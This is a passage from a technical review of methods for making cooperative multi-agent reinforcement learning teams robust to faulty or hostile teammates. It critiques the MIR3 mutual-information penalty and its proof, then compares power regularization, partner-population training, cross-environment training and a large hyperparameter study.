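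I_CLUB = E_{p(h,a)}[log p(a|h)] − E_{p(h)} E_{p(a)}[log p(a|h)].

The first term averages over histories paired with the actions that followed them. The second pairs each history with actions drawn from the whole data set. If actions depend strongly on histories, the real pairs are much more probable than the shuffled ones, and the difference between the two terms is large.

The difference between this bound and the true mutual information is

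E_{p(a)}[log p(a) − E_{p(h)} log p(a|h)].

The mutual information cannot be negative, since p(a) is the average of p(a|h) over histories and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero only if actions and histories are independent.

The bound can be far too high for agents that react reliably. In the copying example, suppose the agent never stays put and follows the teammate's move with a given probability:

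| Probability of copying correctly | True mutual information (nats) | CLUB (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.879 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 2.252 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 3.447 |
| 1 | 0.693 | infinite |

CLUB is infinite for exact copying because the shuffled pairs include actions with zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With CLUB as the penalty, any positive λ therefore rules out perfect copying. The agent stops copying at λ ≈ 1.2 instead of 3.05, and just below that value its best copying policy makes a mistake about 8% of the time.

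CLUB also determines the penalty for each step. The estimate for a step is the log-probability of the chosen action given the history, minus the average log-probability of actions from the rest of the data given that same history. If the agent copies correctly 90% of the time, each correct copy lowers the reward by 1.1λ and each mistake raises it by 1.1λ. The estimate then averages 0.879, as in the table. The penalty has to vary by step because subtracting the same average from every reward would hardly affect which action the agent prefers.

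When the conditional probabilities p(a|h) are unknown, a neural network q(a|h) replaces them, and the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if the network's joint distribution of histories and actions is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the true joint distribution as to the distribution in which histories and actions are independent. Otherwise, if the network's error in KL divergence is at most ε, the estimate differs from the true mutual information by less than ε. Neither result helps much if the network fits badly, which is a real risk in MIR3 because the policy keeps changing and the buffer also contains episodes from older policies.

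A stochastic policy with a few discrete actions hardly needs an estimator, because the policy gives π_i(a|h) directly and averaging this over stored histories gives the overall action probabilities. MADDPG is harder to handle because its actor picks one definite action for each history, so apart from exploration noise its policy resembles the last row of the table. The penalty then depends heavily on how confident the estimator network is.

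The size of λ suggests that this matters in practice. For an agent with ten actions, the mutual information is at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats, so the sum over a team of four is at most 9.2. With λ = 0.0005, the true penalty would be at most 0.005 per step, or 0.7 over an episode of 150 steps, the limit in the StarCraft experiments. Kazari and Dán report a value of 15.3 for a trained team on another StarCraft map. Doubling λ should therefore have little effect on performance, yet Li and colleagues report that performance collapses for λ above 0.0005. A likely explanation is that the estimated penalty was much larger than the true mutual information.

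Li and colleagues also tried other estimators on two StarCraft maps, tuning each separately. CLUB gave the most robust teams, but teams trained with the others were also reasonably robust. One of these, VUB, replaces the overall action distribution with a fixed normal distribution, so it penalises the policy for departing from a prior chosen in advance. Part of MIR3's benefit may therefore come from restraining the policy, whatever the prior.

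### Using the state instead of the history

Histories grow longer with every step, and estimating a separate term for each agent takes time in a large team. Li and colleagues therefore describe a shortcut that replaces I(h;a) with I(s;a), the mutual information between the state and the joint action, which needs only one call to the estimator for the whole team. They say I(s;a) is still an upper bound on I(h;a) because the state contains more information than the agents' histories. Their pseudocode still uses the separate history terms, so it is unclear which version produced which results.

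The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, gives the opposite relation. Decentralised agents access the state only through their histories. Given the joint history, the state provides no further information about the actions, so I(s;a) ≤ I(h;a).

The gap between I(h;a) and I(s;a) can be as large as I(h;a) itself. Suppose a light flashes red or green with equal probability and goes out, leaving no trace in the environment. Two steps later, the agent moves left if the flash was red and right if it was green. Its history determines its action, so I(h;a) = 0.693 nats. The current state is the same in both cases, so I(s;a) = 0. A penalty based on the state would miss this dependence on memory, as well as any reaction to a teammate's earlier action that left no trace in the current state. CLUB's overestimate might make up for the shortfall in some tasks, but this isn't guaranteed.

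### The penalty as a bottleneck

Li and colleagues give two intuitive explanations of why the penalty should help. The first treats the policy as an information bottleneck, which compresses an input and keeps only what is needed to predict a target. Here the input is the history, the compressed representation is the action, and the reward replaces the target. The agent should therefore use as little of its history as the task allows. In their illustration, the task fails because one agent waits, assuming another will act. An agent trained with MIR3 is supposed to act by itself when necessary.

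The penalty removes reactions that don't increase reward, because dropping them lowers the penalty by λ per nat without lowering reward. But the agent still relies on a teammate whenever doing so adds more to the training reward than to the penalty. The penalty applies to everything the agent observes, so it also discourages reacting to enemies and obstacles.

### The penalty as an action prior

The second account uses the KL form of mutual information, the average of D_KL(π(a|h) ‖ p(a)) over histories, where p(a) is the overall frequency of each action. MIR3 therefore penalises an agent when its behaviour in a particular history differs from its average behaviour. Li and colleagues call p(a) a robust action prior. They argue that in StarCraft, advancing and attacking are useful in most situations, while the value of concentrating fire depends on the moment. An agent that stays close to its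 usual actions should still do something sensible when a teammate fails. They also expect exploration around these actions to preserve some of the more intricate tactics.

An ordinary entropy bonus has the same form with a different prior. If U gives equal probability to each of |A| actions, then

H(a|h) = log|A| − E_h[D_KL(π(a|h) ‖ U)].

The entropy bonus pushes the policy towards random choice, whereas MIR3's mutual information penalty pushes it towards the agent's overall action frequencies. Suppose two actions are equally valuable in a certain history, and the agent chooses the first 90% of the time overall. In that history, the best policy under the entropy bonus chooses each action half the time, while the best policy under the mutual information penalty chooses the first 90% of the time. This can reinforce existing preferences, because the penalty for choosing an action grows as the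 action becomes rarer.

Rare reactions are therefore penalised heavily. An agent that advances in 99% of steps and retreats in the 1% where it is in danger has a mutual information of only 0.056 nats per step, but that comes to 5.6 nats for each retreat, eight times the penalty for each copied move in the earlier example. An entropy bonus adds no such penalty, since an agent that always advances is just as predictable as this one once the history is known. Penalising rare reactions is a drawback for robustness, because a teammate's failure is a rare event that may call for a different response.

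The frequencies p(a) also come from nominal play, so common actions are only known to work with reliable teammates. Attacking in StarCraft probably remains useful when a teammate fails, but in the crate game the common action is Cooperate, which earns nothing if the other robot idles. None of the baselines Li and colleagues name is a plain entropy bonus, so their comparison does not show how much the learned prior adds.

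### The claimed lower bound

Li and colleagues also describe MIR3 as provably robust. Their proof starts from control as inference, a framework that Levine sets out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). The framework introduces a variable that indicates whether each step is optimal, and sets the probability that it is to exp(r), where r is the step's reward. Given that every step is optimal, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory whose total reward is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

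Levine warns that applying this directly to an environment with random outcomes makes an agent seek risk. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or one worth 0, its value is calculated as log[(e¹⁰ + e⁰)/2] ≈ 9.3 instead of its expected value of 5. Holding the transition probabilities fixed and fitting only the policy, as Li and colleagues also do, avoids this problem. Minimising the KL divergence between the policy's trajectories and the optimal ones then means maximising the return plus the policy's entropy.

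Adding these entropies to the defenders' objective gives

J(π) = Σ_t E₀[r_t + H(a_t|h_t)] + E_φ { min over π_α of Σ_t E_φ,α[r_t + H(a_t|h_t)] },

where E₀ averages over nominal trajectories and E_φ,α over trajectories in threat scenario φ with attacker π_α. The proposition is

J(π) ≥ Σ_t E₀[r_t − λI(h_t;a_t)].

If the inequality holds and its two sides are close, a team can raise its robust objective by maximising the right-hand side, which requires no attacker. The proof sets λ to 1, since dividing all rewards by λ has the same effect.

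Li and colleagues themselves discuss one of the proof's assumptions, the uniform coverage of histories. The other objections below, like the earlier one about states and histories, do not come from a published source, but a few lines of algebra are enough to check each one.

### The attacked part of the objective

The derivation first uses importance sampling to express the value under attack through nominal trajectories. This technique reweights recorded events by how much more or less likely they would be under another policy. The paper multiplies each step's reward by π̂(**a**|**h**, φ)/π(**a**|**h**), the ratio for the current action. This corrects for the action but not for the history, which an attacker has usually been changing for many steps. A correct weight is the product of the ratios for all steps so far. For example, if a teammate idles 10% of the time in training and always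 idles under attack, the weight after three idle steps in a row should be 1,000 instead of 10. If the teammate never idles in training, no weight is enough. The MIR3 algorithm does not compute these weights, so the mistake affects only the theory.

Next, the proof links the attacker's policy to the defender's. In control as inference, the best policy chooses each action with probability exp[Q(s,a) − V(s)], where V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s,a) da makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the attacker wants the opposite, the proof gives it probabilities proportional to exp[−Q(s,a)] and concludes that

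log π_α(a|h) = −log π(a|h) + c,

where c is a constant that it then ignores.

However, c can differ from state to state. With two actions, an indifferent defender gives each a probability of 0.5, the attacker does the same, and c = 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39. If the defender's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the attacker's are 0.1 and 0.9, and c = ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −2.41. With 0.99 and 0.01, c falls to −4.62. So c depends on the policy that the objective is supposed to evaluate. In addition, the formula for π describes an optimal policy, but training needs a bound that holds for every policy it might compare.

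Another weak point is that the substituted attacker gives some probability to every action, so it is usually less harmful than the worst-case attacker in the objective. Replacing an attacker with a weaker one raises the value under attack, but a lower bound requires a substitution that does not raise it.

For discrete actions, the mistake about c is harmless. A probability is at most 1, so log π_α is never positive and −log π is never negative. Replacing −log π with log π_α can therefore only lower the expression, whichever policy the attacker follows. The proof also replaces −log π with log π for the sound agents, which is valid for the same reason.

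The rendezvous and quadrotor experiments both used continuous control, where actions have probability densities that can exceed 1. An agent that chooses uniformly from an interval of width 0.01 has a density of 100, and ln 100 = 4.6, so the sign change would require −4.6 to be at least 4.6. The proposition itself also fails. If a single agent chooses from this interval regardless of its history, in a one-step task where every action earns 1, its mutual information is zero, so the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side contains two rewards and two entropies and is at most 2 − 9.2 = −7.2. A narrower interval makes the left-hand side even lower, so adding a fixed constant cannot make the inequality hold in general.

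The derivation then drops the rewards earned under attack. This step is valid if no reward can be negative, but many tasks give negative rewards for each collision or each metre left to travel. For example, subtracting 10 from all payoffs in the crate game leaves the best policies unchanged, but joint cooperation then earns 0 normally and −10 when one member idles. This gives J = −10, which is below the proposition's lower bound of 0.

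### Coverage of histories

After these steps, the attacked part contains only logarithms of action probabilities. To turn them into an entropy, Li and colleagues assume uniform coverage, which in the proof means that every history is equally probable once all threat scenarios are averaged. (The journal version prints log p(h) = 1/c. The preprint has p(h) = 1/c, which must be what is meant.)

The *MIR2* preprint acknowledges that the assumption may be strong but defends it as a reasonable prior when nothing is known about the attack, because a uniform distribution at least includes every scenario. The preprint also concedes that the assumption may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose, and it leaves a more general proof to future work.

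In the journal version, Li and colleagues add that many papers on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data, need coverage assumptions. They also point out that MIR3 did well in tests with one or two adversaries, which violate the assumption. They even consider the assumption favourable for robustness, because it takes every possible trajectory into account.

The test results are evidence for the method, but they don't support the proof, because the tests violate its assumption. The comparison with offline learning is also imperfect, because coverage there usually means that the recorded data include the situations the learned policy will meet, while MIR3 records only nominal episodes. Uniform histories are also an odd model of an attack. With five actions and ten possible observations, there are about 10¹⁷ histories of ten steps, most of which the environment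 may make impossible or extremely rare. A worst-case attacker steers the team into the few histories where it does most harm, rather than spreading its effort evenly.

Even with uniform coverage, the final step combines entropies from different distributions. Mutual information is H(a) − H(a|h), with both entropies measured on the same data. The proof subtracts H(a|h) on nominal trajectories from H(a) on attacked ones and uses the result as the nominal mutual information.

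Suppose an agent advances when it sees its teammate and waits when it doesn't, and in training it always sees the teammate. Its nominal mutual information is zero because it always advances. If attacks made the teammate visible only half the time, the overall action entropy would be 0.693 nats, and the proof's expression would subtract that amount, while the algorithm subtracts nothing. MIR3 does not directly penalise reactions to events that never occur in training, which include most of what a compromised teammate might do. It can affect these reactions only indirectly, through how a neural network trained on familiar histories generalises to unfamiliar ones, which the theory does not address.

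Li and colleagues also prove that learning with the penalised reward converges. Their proof compares two value estimates under the same policy and penalty, so it shows that repeated updates converge to that policy's value. It doesn't show that training reaches the best policy, because the penalty changes whenever the policy does.

### Why the bound says little about mutual information

The proposition has a much shorter proof when actions are discrete and rewards are non-negative. Every term in J(π), including the value under attack, is then at least zero. Dropping the terms under attack and the nominal entropy leaves the nominal return, so J(π) ≥ Σ_t E₀[r_t]. Subtracting λI(h;a) can only lower the right-hand side, so the proposition follows without control as inference, importance sampling or any assumption about histories.

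This proof works for any nonnegative penalty. Subtracting the distance the robots travel, or the number of times they turn left, would also give a lower bound on J(π), so the inequality is no reason to prefer mutual information. A useful bound would also have to stay close to the objective, or at least rank policies in roughly the same order.

The crate game shows that maximising this bound can select the wrong policy. Each robot chooses once and observes nothing beforehand, so always cooperating and always playing Solo both have zero mutual information between histories and actions. The bound is 10 when all robots cooperate and 6 when all play Solo. With one compromised robot and equal weight on normal and attacked performance, the true objective is 10 for cooperation and 12 for Solo. The bound is valid for both policies but ranks them in the wrong order, and changing λ doesn't alter the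 ranking because neither policy incurs a penalty.

Repeating the game doesn't help. Suppose one agent always cooperates and another switches permanently to Solo after seeing its teammate idle. If the teammate never idles in training, both agents earn 10 per round with zero mutual information, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the second. But if the teammate then breaks down and idles for ten rounds, the first agent earns 0 and the second earns 54. Exploration noise in training can even favour the first agent, because the second loses reward by switching permanently after one random idle round, and the penalty lowers its objective further for reacting at all.

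## Reducing reliance on particular teammates

MIR3 penalises an agent for depending on its history, whether or not a faulty teammate could cause harm through that dependence. A more selective penalty would apply only where a teammate's failure would reduce the reward. Researchers can also vary the partners an agent trains with, without changing the objective, so that the agent cannot rely on one partner's habits.

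### Penalising power over a teammate's reward

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define power as the most that one agent could lower another's return by changing its action for a single step. The power of agent j over agent i in state s is

power(i, j | s, π) = E[r + U_i(s′)] − min over a_j of E[r′ + U_i(s″)],

where U_i is the return that agent i expects afterwards. The usual actions lead to reward r and state s′, while r′ and s″ follow if agent j takes action a_j instead. Agent j then returns to its policy. Each agent maximises its task return minus λ times its teammates' average power over it, added up over the states it visits.

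In the crate game, a teammate has a power of 10 over a robot that cooperates, because the teammate could reduce the reward from 10 to 0 by idling, but no power over a robot that plays Solo. Joint cooperation therefore scores 10 − 10λ and joint Solo scores 6, so Solo is better if λ exceeds 0.4. The mutual information penalty is zero in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

Power also distinguishes the two versions of the copying example, in which copying a teammate's move earns 10 and staying put earns 8. If the agents only have to be on the same side, the teammate has no power, since copying earns 10 whichever way the teammate moves. If the teammate is leading the agent to a hidden target, a wrong move by the teammate reduces the reward by 10, and staying put becomes the better choice when λ exceeds 0.2. The penalty therefore discourages copying only when it is risky. But computing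 the penalty requires knowing what would happen if the teammate acted differently, and undisturbed episodes don't provide that information.

The penalty has to apply in every state, including states that only a failure can produce. Li and Dennis give the example of workers who can work separately or form an efficient assembly line that any one of them can stop. If the penalty covered only the starting state, the workers would begin by working separately. But once one of them had failed, nothing would discourage the others from forming an assembly line with it.

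### Injected attacks compared with an added reward term

Li and Dennis trained agents for this objective with two algorithms. In Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), at each step, an adversary has probability λ of replacing a teammate's action with a harmful one. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) uses a simulator at each step to predict the harmful action's outcome, without changing the teammate's actual action, and subtracts λ times the estimated loss from the learning agent's reward.

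They compared the algorithms in Overcooked, a simplified kitchen game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. One cook could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needed three of the same ingredient. Each cook had a distant private pot, and they shared a closer one. The cooks made the most soups, nine per episode, when one of them used the shared pot, but the other could ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. They made eight when both used their private pots.

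In a second version, called Explosion, mixing ingredients incurred a penalty of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task and training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217 ± 48 | 204 ± 26 |
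| Kitchen, SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118 ± 40 | 71 ± 14 |
| Kitchen, PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86 ± 9 | 77 ± 19 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 ± 0.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 |

In the ordinary kitchen, both algorithms reduced task reward by about 10% and total power by more than half. PRIM did somewhat better for the first cook, but the difference is within the spread between runs. In Explosion, only PRIM removed the danger without a large loss of reward. SBPR's adversary acted in about 1% of the 105-step episodes, so the agents rarely experienced an explosion, whereas PRIM estimated the possible loss at every step. SBPR's agents did learn to avoid explosions when the adversary always tried to interact with whatever was in front of it, but their task reward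 fell to 65.5 in three runs.

This comparison favours an added reward term when failures are rare and severe. When failures are common, SBPR also trains for something other than the stated objective. Power measures the effect of a single changed action, but with λ = 0.25, SBPR's adversary acts about 26 times per episode.

PRIM's penalty depends on finding the teammate's most harmful action, so it does not show that a team can be made robust without attacks. Like ERNIE, PRIM is a hybrid that uses the attack only in the learning update. Li and Dennis trained an adversary to find the most harmful action, though trying all six possible actions worked about as well. They also started episodes in random states so that the agents could learn the value of states that a failure might produce.

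The evaluation measured power by exhaustively searching over single actions and did not include an attacker trained to act over many steps. Low power does not guarantee protection against such an attacker. For example, if a load falls only when a teammate lets go for two steps in a row, that teammate has no one-step power, but a lasting fault would be disastrous.

### When influence helps and when it spreads failure

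Some methods reward agents for influencing one another. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent estimates its influence by considering other actions it might have taken and using a learned model of its teammates to predict how they would have responded. In social dilemmas, where selfish behaviour benefits the individual but harms the group, the influence reward led to higher collective reward than strong baselines, which often failed to learn at all.

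Influence is useful when one agent knows something the others need. In the hidden-target example, copying the teammate is better than staying put if the teammate is right more than 80% of the time. A bonus for influence can also help a team learn to signal such information, since the agents get no reward from a signal until one has learned to send it and the other to follow it.

Following a teammate spreads failure when agents cannot check what they follow. Suppose ten robots move in a line and each copies the one in front. A fault in the first robot misleads the other nine, and a fault in a randomly chosen robot misleads 4.5 others on average. If each robot followed its own sensor instead, a fault would affect only the robot that had it.

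Agents can also coordinate without influencing each other. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* lists MAVEN, SIC and VM3-AC among methods that increase the mutual information between each agent and a shared hidden variable. If nobody can alter that variable during an episode, a broken robot cannot mislead the others through it, although they may still need the broken robot to do its part. The paper's warning that coordination amplifies failures is therefore most convincing for signals that pass between agents. The paper does not give a measurement of this effect where it makes the argument.

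### Why self-play produces private conventions

An agent can also depend on habits it shares with its training partner. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. If an agent and its copy in self-play keep right slightly more than half the time, keeping right earns slightly more reward, so training strengthens the preference until they always keep right. Another pair may settle on keeping left. Each pair passes every time, but robots from two separately trained pairs have only a 50% chance of sharing the same habit. If a task involves ten such arbitrary choices, the chance that all of them match is about 0.1%.

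Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain why training does not correct this reliance. Once two agents in a cooperative game have found one good solution, neither gains by trying another alone. In a competitive game, each agent keeps facing new behaviour because its opponent gets more reward by finding its flaws.

Ad hoc teamwork is also called zero-shot coordination, though in its narrower sense that term means coordinating with a partner from a separate run of the same training algorithm. Cross-play between such runs can overstate an agent's ability to adapt if every run learns the same convention. To guard against this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained with different algorithms.

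### Populations of cooperative partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play (FCP), which has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save every agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze the saved policies and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from among them.

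The separate runs provide different conventions, and the saved versions provide different levels of skill. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. Training all the agents together would not have the same effect, since they tend to converge on similar behaviour.

Strouse and colleagues tested FCP in five Overcooked kitchens. They paired it with a model of human play, with unfamiliar self-play agents and with untrained networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered and the standard deviation over five runs.

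| Test partner | Full FCP | Only fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 0.4 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 ± 0.1 | 6.9 ± 0.1 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |

Removing the less skilled partners from training hurt performance with every kind of test partner. Varying the partners' network design recovered only part of the loss, with 3.2 deliveries when the agent played alongside untrained networks. In games with 114 people, FCP delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, by population training or with a model of human play, and participants preferred it as a partner.

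The result with untrained networks comes closest to a test of broken teammates. FCP's training partners included untrained networks, though not the ones used in the test. An untrained partner can be nearly useless, but like exploration noise, it is not an adversarial perturbation.

Training with such partners can reward an agent for learning to respond to a failure. Suppose the crate game is repeated and an untrained robot chooses each of its three actions a third of the time. Cooperating with it earns 5.33 per round on average, while Solo earns 6. An agent that recognises this partner and switches to Solo therefore gains 0.67 per round. Training with only reliable partners would never reward this switch.

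Agents trained from random starting points may still learn the same convention, and Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games might require an unrealistically large population. Adversarial diversity addresses the problem by training new policies to do well with copies of themselves and badly with the existing population. In the corridor, if the existing robots keep right, the new ones learn to keep left.

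However, an agent can meet this objective by sabotage. It might begin with a secret signal, cooperate if its partner returns the signal and block the task otherwise. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. To enforce this, the method gives each agent a second partner, called a manipulator. The agent learns only to maximise its reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to steer the agent's learning so that the agent scores badly with the rest of the population. Lauffer and colleagues report that this prevents self-sabotage and makes agents more robust to different partners.

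A related method, GOAT, searches for difficult partners among those that a generative model can simulate. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) argues that this keeps the partners realistic because the model can produce only valid cooperative behaviour. GOAT outperformed five other methods in Overcooked, and the researchers also tested it with people. Both GOAT and the robust training by Lauffer and colleagues are still adversarial training, though limited to cooperative partners.

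Requiring partners to be rational also excludes from consideration some of the failures that matter for robustness. If the crate game is changed slightly so that the team earns 6.1 when both robots play Solo, idling is never a best response. An agent that always cooperates then earns at least 6 with every rational partner but nothing with a robot that has broken down.

### Varying the environment instead of the partner

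Jha and colleagues instead used cross-environment cooperation (CEC), which needs no population. One agent trains in self-play while the environment changes from episode to episode. A convention such as "the red robot goes up" stops working when the goals move, so the agent has to learn rules that apply more widely.

The simplest task requires two agents to reach different goal squares. On the original layout, an ideal partner would earn a normalised reward of 0.955. CEC earned 0.931 there with unfamiliar partners, even though it had never trained on that layout. When each agent could see only the squares around it, CEC scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners in new layouts, compared with 0.61 for a population method and 0.03 for ordinary self-play. CEC dropped to 0.404 in a version with more than one valid pair of goals, where the population method scored 0.251 and self-play 0.083.

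For Overcooked, the researchers built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained every method for three billion steps and kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training. CEC still had a higher average cross-play score in those kitchens than every other method except a version of CEC that received extra training in each one. FCP scored zero in 100 new kitchens, as did E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions.

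Eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. Participants rated CEC the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to people may reduce the score when those people play badly.

Combining varied kitchens with noisy partners worked worse than varying the kitchens alone. When the partner acted randomly half the time during CEC training, the cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The researchers think this combination may need a larger network and longer training.

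CEC also needed memory in the goal-square task, where agents never earned a positive reward without a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. MIR3 penalizes the use of history, so adding its penalty to partner-varied training could make it harder for agents to adapt.

The Overcooked results may have another explanation. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that agents fail with new partners in the original game largely because they reach states they rarely saw in training, and concluded that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. CEC and FCP both expose agents to many more states, so their high scores may be weak evidence that the agents understand a partner's intentions. Wider experience is still useful for robustness, since a broken teammate also leads to unfamiliar states. But in the redesigned game, even exhaustive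 coverage of states was not enough for good coordination.

### Partners who make mistakes or have other goals

Populations have to contain suitable partners, which researchers often select by trial and error. A model of bounded rationality can generate imperfect behaviour more systematically. In the common quantal response model, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/ε), so a larger ε makes its choices more random.

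In the crate game, if a robot's teammate always cooperates, cooperating is worth 10 to the robot, playing Solo 6 and idling 0. With ε = 2, the robot cooperates 87.6% of the time, plays Solo 11.9% and idles 0.6%. Idling is therefore both the most harmful mistake and the rarest, but a broken robot may idle at every step.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) proposes *Albatross*, a method that prepares agents for partners of different rationality. Albatross earned more reward than all baselines in four of the five standard Overcooked kitchens, but not in Forced Coordination, where the reward depends heavily on the other cook. This is a concern for robustness because a faulty teammate does the most harm in tasks of that kind.

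In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021) train a decision-maker, such as a tax authority, whose interests differ from those of the agents it deals with. Their algorithm looks for the agents' behaviour that is worst for the decision-maker, while ensuring that no agent could gain more than a set amount by changing its own strategy. This limit allows for agents that optimise imperfectly or have slightly different goals from those expected.

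In a randomly generated matrix game, a decision-maker trained with ordinary agents scored 104 with them and −232 with agents whose objectives also included harming it. Training with this search and a generous limit raised these scores to 221 and −53. Training against the harmful agents gave 131 and −47, so the search provided nearly as much protection without using those agents in training. But the results varied widely, and the researchers kept only the best 10 of 20 runs for each method.

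The advantage was less consistent in a simulated economy. The ordinary learned tax policy scored 386 with the taxpayers it had trained with and 123 with more risk-averse ones. The robust policy scored 375 and 164, but a standard tax formula scored higher in both cases, with 381 and 189.

Limiting the reward an agent can give up is not a good way to model a broken teammate. A robot that idles a fraction q of the time while its partner cooperates gives up 10q, so a limit of 2 lets it idle in at most 20% of rounds. Permanent idling requires a limit of 10, which also allows every other behaviour in the game.

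*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines bounded rationality, in the form of an entropy bonus, with the risk aversion that Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi proposed. This is meant to discourage free-riding, in which one agent leaves most of the work to the other. A free-rider does well in training but badly with a partner that contributes less, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to do some of the work itself.

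In their example, two robots push an object, and each is penalised for its own effort. With no risk aversion, each provides a third of the force needed to reach the target, although both would be better off if each provided 40%. Moderate risk aversion moves them towards that level, while too much makes them push harder than is worthwhile.

Their theorem for two players measures free-riding as the difference between the players' costs. If the risk-aversion parameter τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and the entropy bonus, the difference is at most δ in every equilibrium. Quadrupling τ therefore halves this bound. The gain depends on private costs, which agents in a standard Dec-POMDP do not have because they share the whole reward.

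Qu, Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with their algorithm, SRPO, cooperated more reliably with unseen partners than those trained independently in the ordinary way. They also found that increasing the entropy bonus alone did not stop free-riding. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes another form of risk aversion, which penalises the variance that other agents' actions cause in an agent's reward. That penalty is zero if the teammate always cooperates in training, even if the agent depends completely on the teammate. The power penalty would still be 10 in the crate game, because it covers actions the teammate never takes.

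### Hostile and broken teammates

Training with varied cooperative partners may not expose an agent to the failures that a robust team has to withstand. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) found that research on unfamiliar teammates had almost always assumed that those teammates wanted to cooperate, and named only one earlier exception. There still appears to be no published experiment in which researchers trained an agent with varied cooperative partners, froze its policy and then trained a worst-case attacker against it. Lauffer and colleagues search for weaknesses in pretrained agents, but they require the attackers to be rational, which rules out plain sabotage.

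Learning to adapt could even create a new weakness. In the repeated crate game, the agent that switches to Solo when its teammate idles, and back when its teammate cooperates, copes well with a lasting breakdown. An attacker can do more damage by idling whenever the agent cooperates and cooperating whenever it plays Solo. The reward then alternates between 0 and 6, averaging 3, while an agent that always played Solo would earn 6. No partner trained to cooperate would behave this way, so training with a cooperative population would not teach the agent to guard against it.

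## Robustness from ordinary training settings

Hyperparameters are training choices such as the learning rate and whether agents share a network. They can affect how a team copes with disturbances even if it encounters none in training. In October 2025, Li, Mao and colleagues published a large study of how much hyperparameters matter, scoring robustness and resilience separately.

### Design of the 2025 study

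The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO in which each agent has its own policy. Of the 18 tasks, six involved robotic hands, six quadrotor swarms, three traffic control and three voltage control on a power grid. All four environments are simulations, though the researchers call them real-world because they model real robots or use real data.

Starting from shared default settings, the researchers varied 15 hyperparameters one at a time, which gave 34 versions of each team. They then froze the policies and scored each version 27 times, once without a disturbance and once during and once after each of 13 disturbances. With five random seeds, this makes 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 experiments. Most of these are tests of already trained teams, and the calculation doesn't include the three algorithms, so the number of training runs is unclear. The study took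 about 230,000 GPU hours.

Six disturbances affected observations and six affected actions. In each group, the disturbances were random, greedily harmful at each step, or learned by an attacker, and each type was applied either slightly to all agents or more strongly to one. According to the main text, action disturbances replaced all agents' policies 10% of the time or one agent's policy 20% of the time. In the appendix, however, the learned attacker controlled its single victim all the time.

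The last disturbance changed environment parameters, such as mass or speed, and only the worst of 50 trials counted. Some of these parameters are reward weights, including the collision penalty, so a low score may partly reflect stricter scoring rather than worse behaviour.

To compare settings across tasks, Li, Mao and colleagues divided the change in reward by what default training had gained:

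(R_new − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained).

If an untrained team earns 20, the default team 100 and the new one 120, the improvement is 25%, because the gain from training rises from 80 to 100. This measure becomes unstable when a disturbance removes most of the benefit of training. If the default team earns only 22, an increase to 30 counts as a 400% improvement. This may help explain why a single setting could change robustness by up to 1,123% in one task, compared with at most 190% for undisturbed performance. The researchers limited extreme values before averaging.

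### Whether good cooperation predicts robustness

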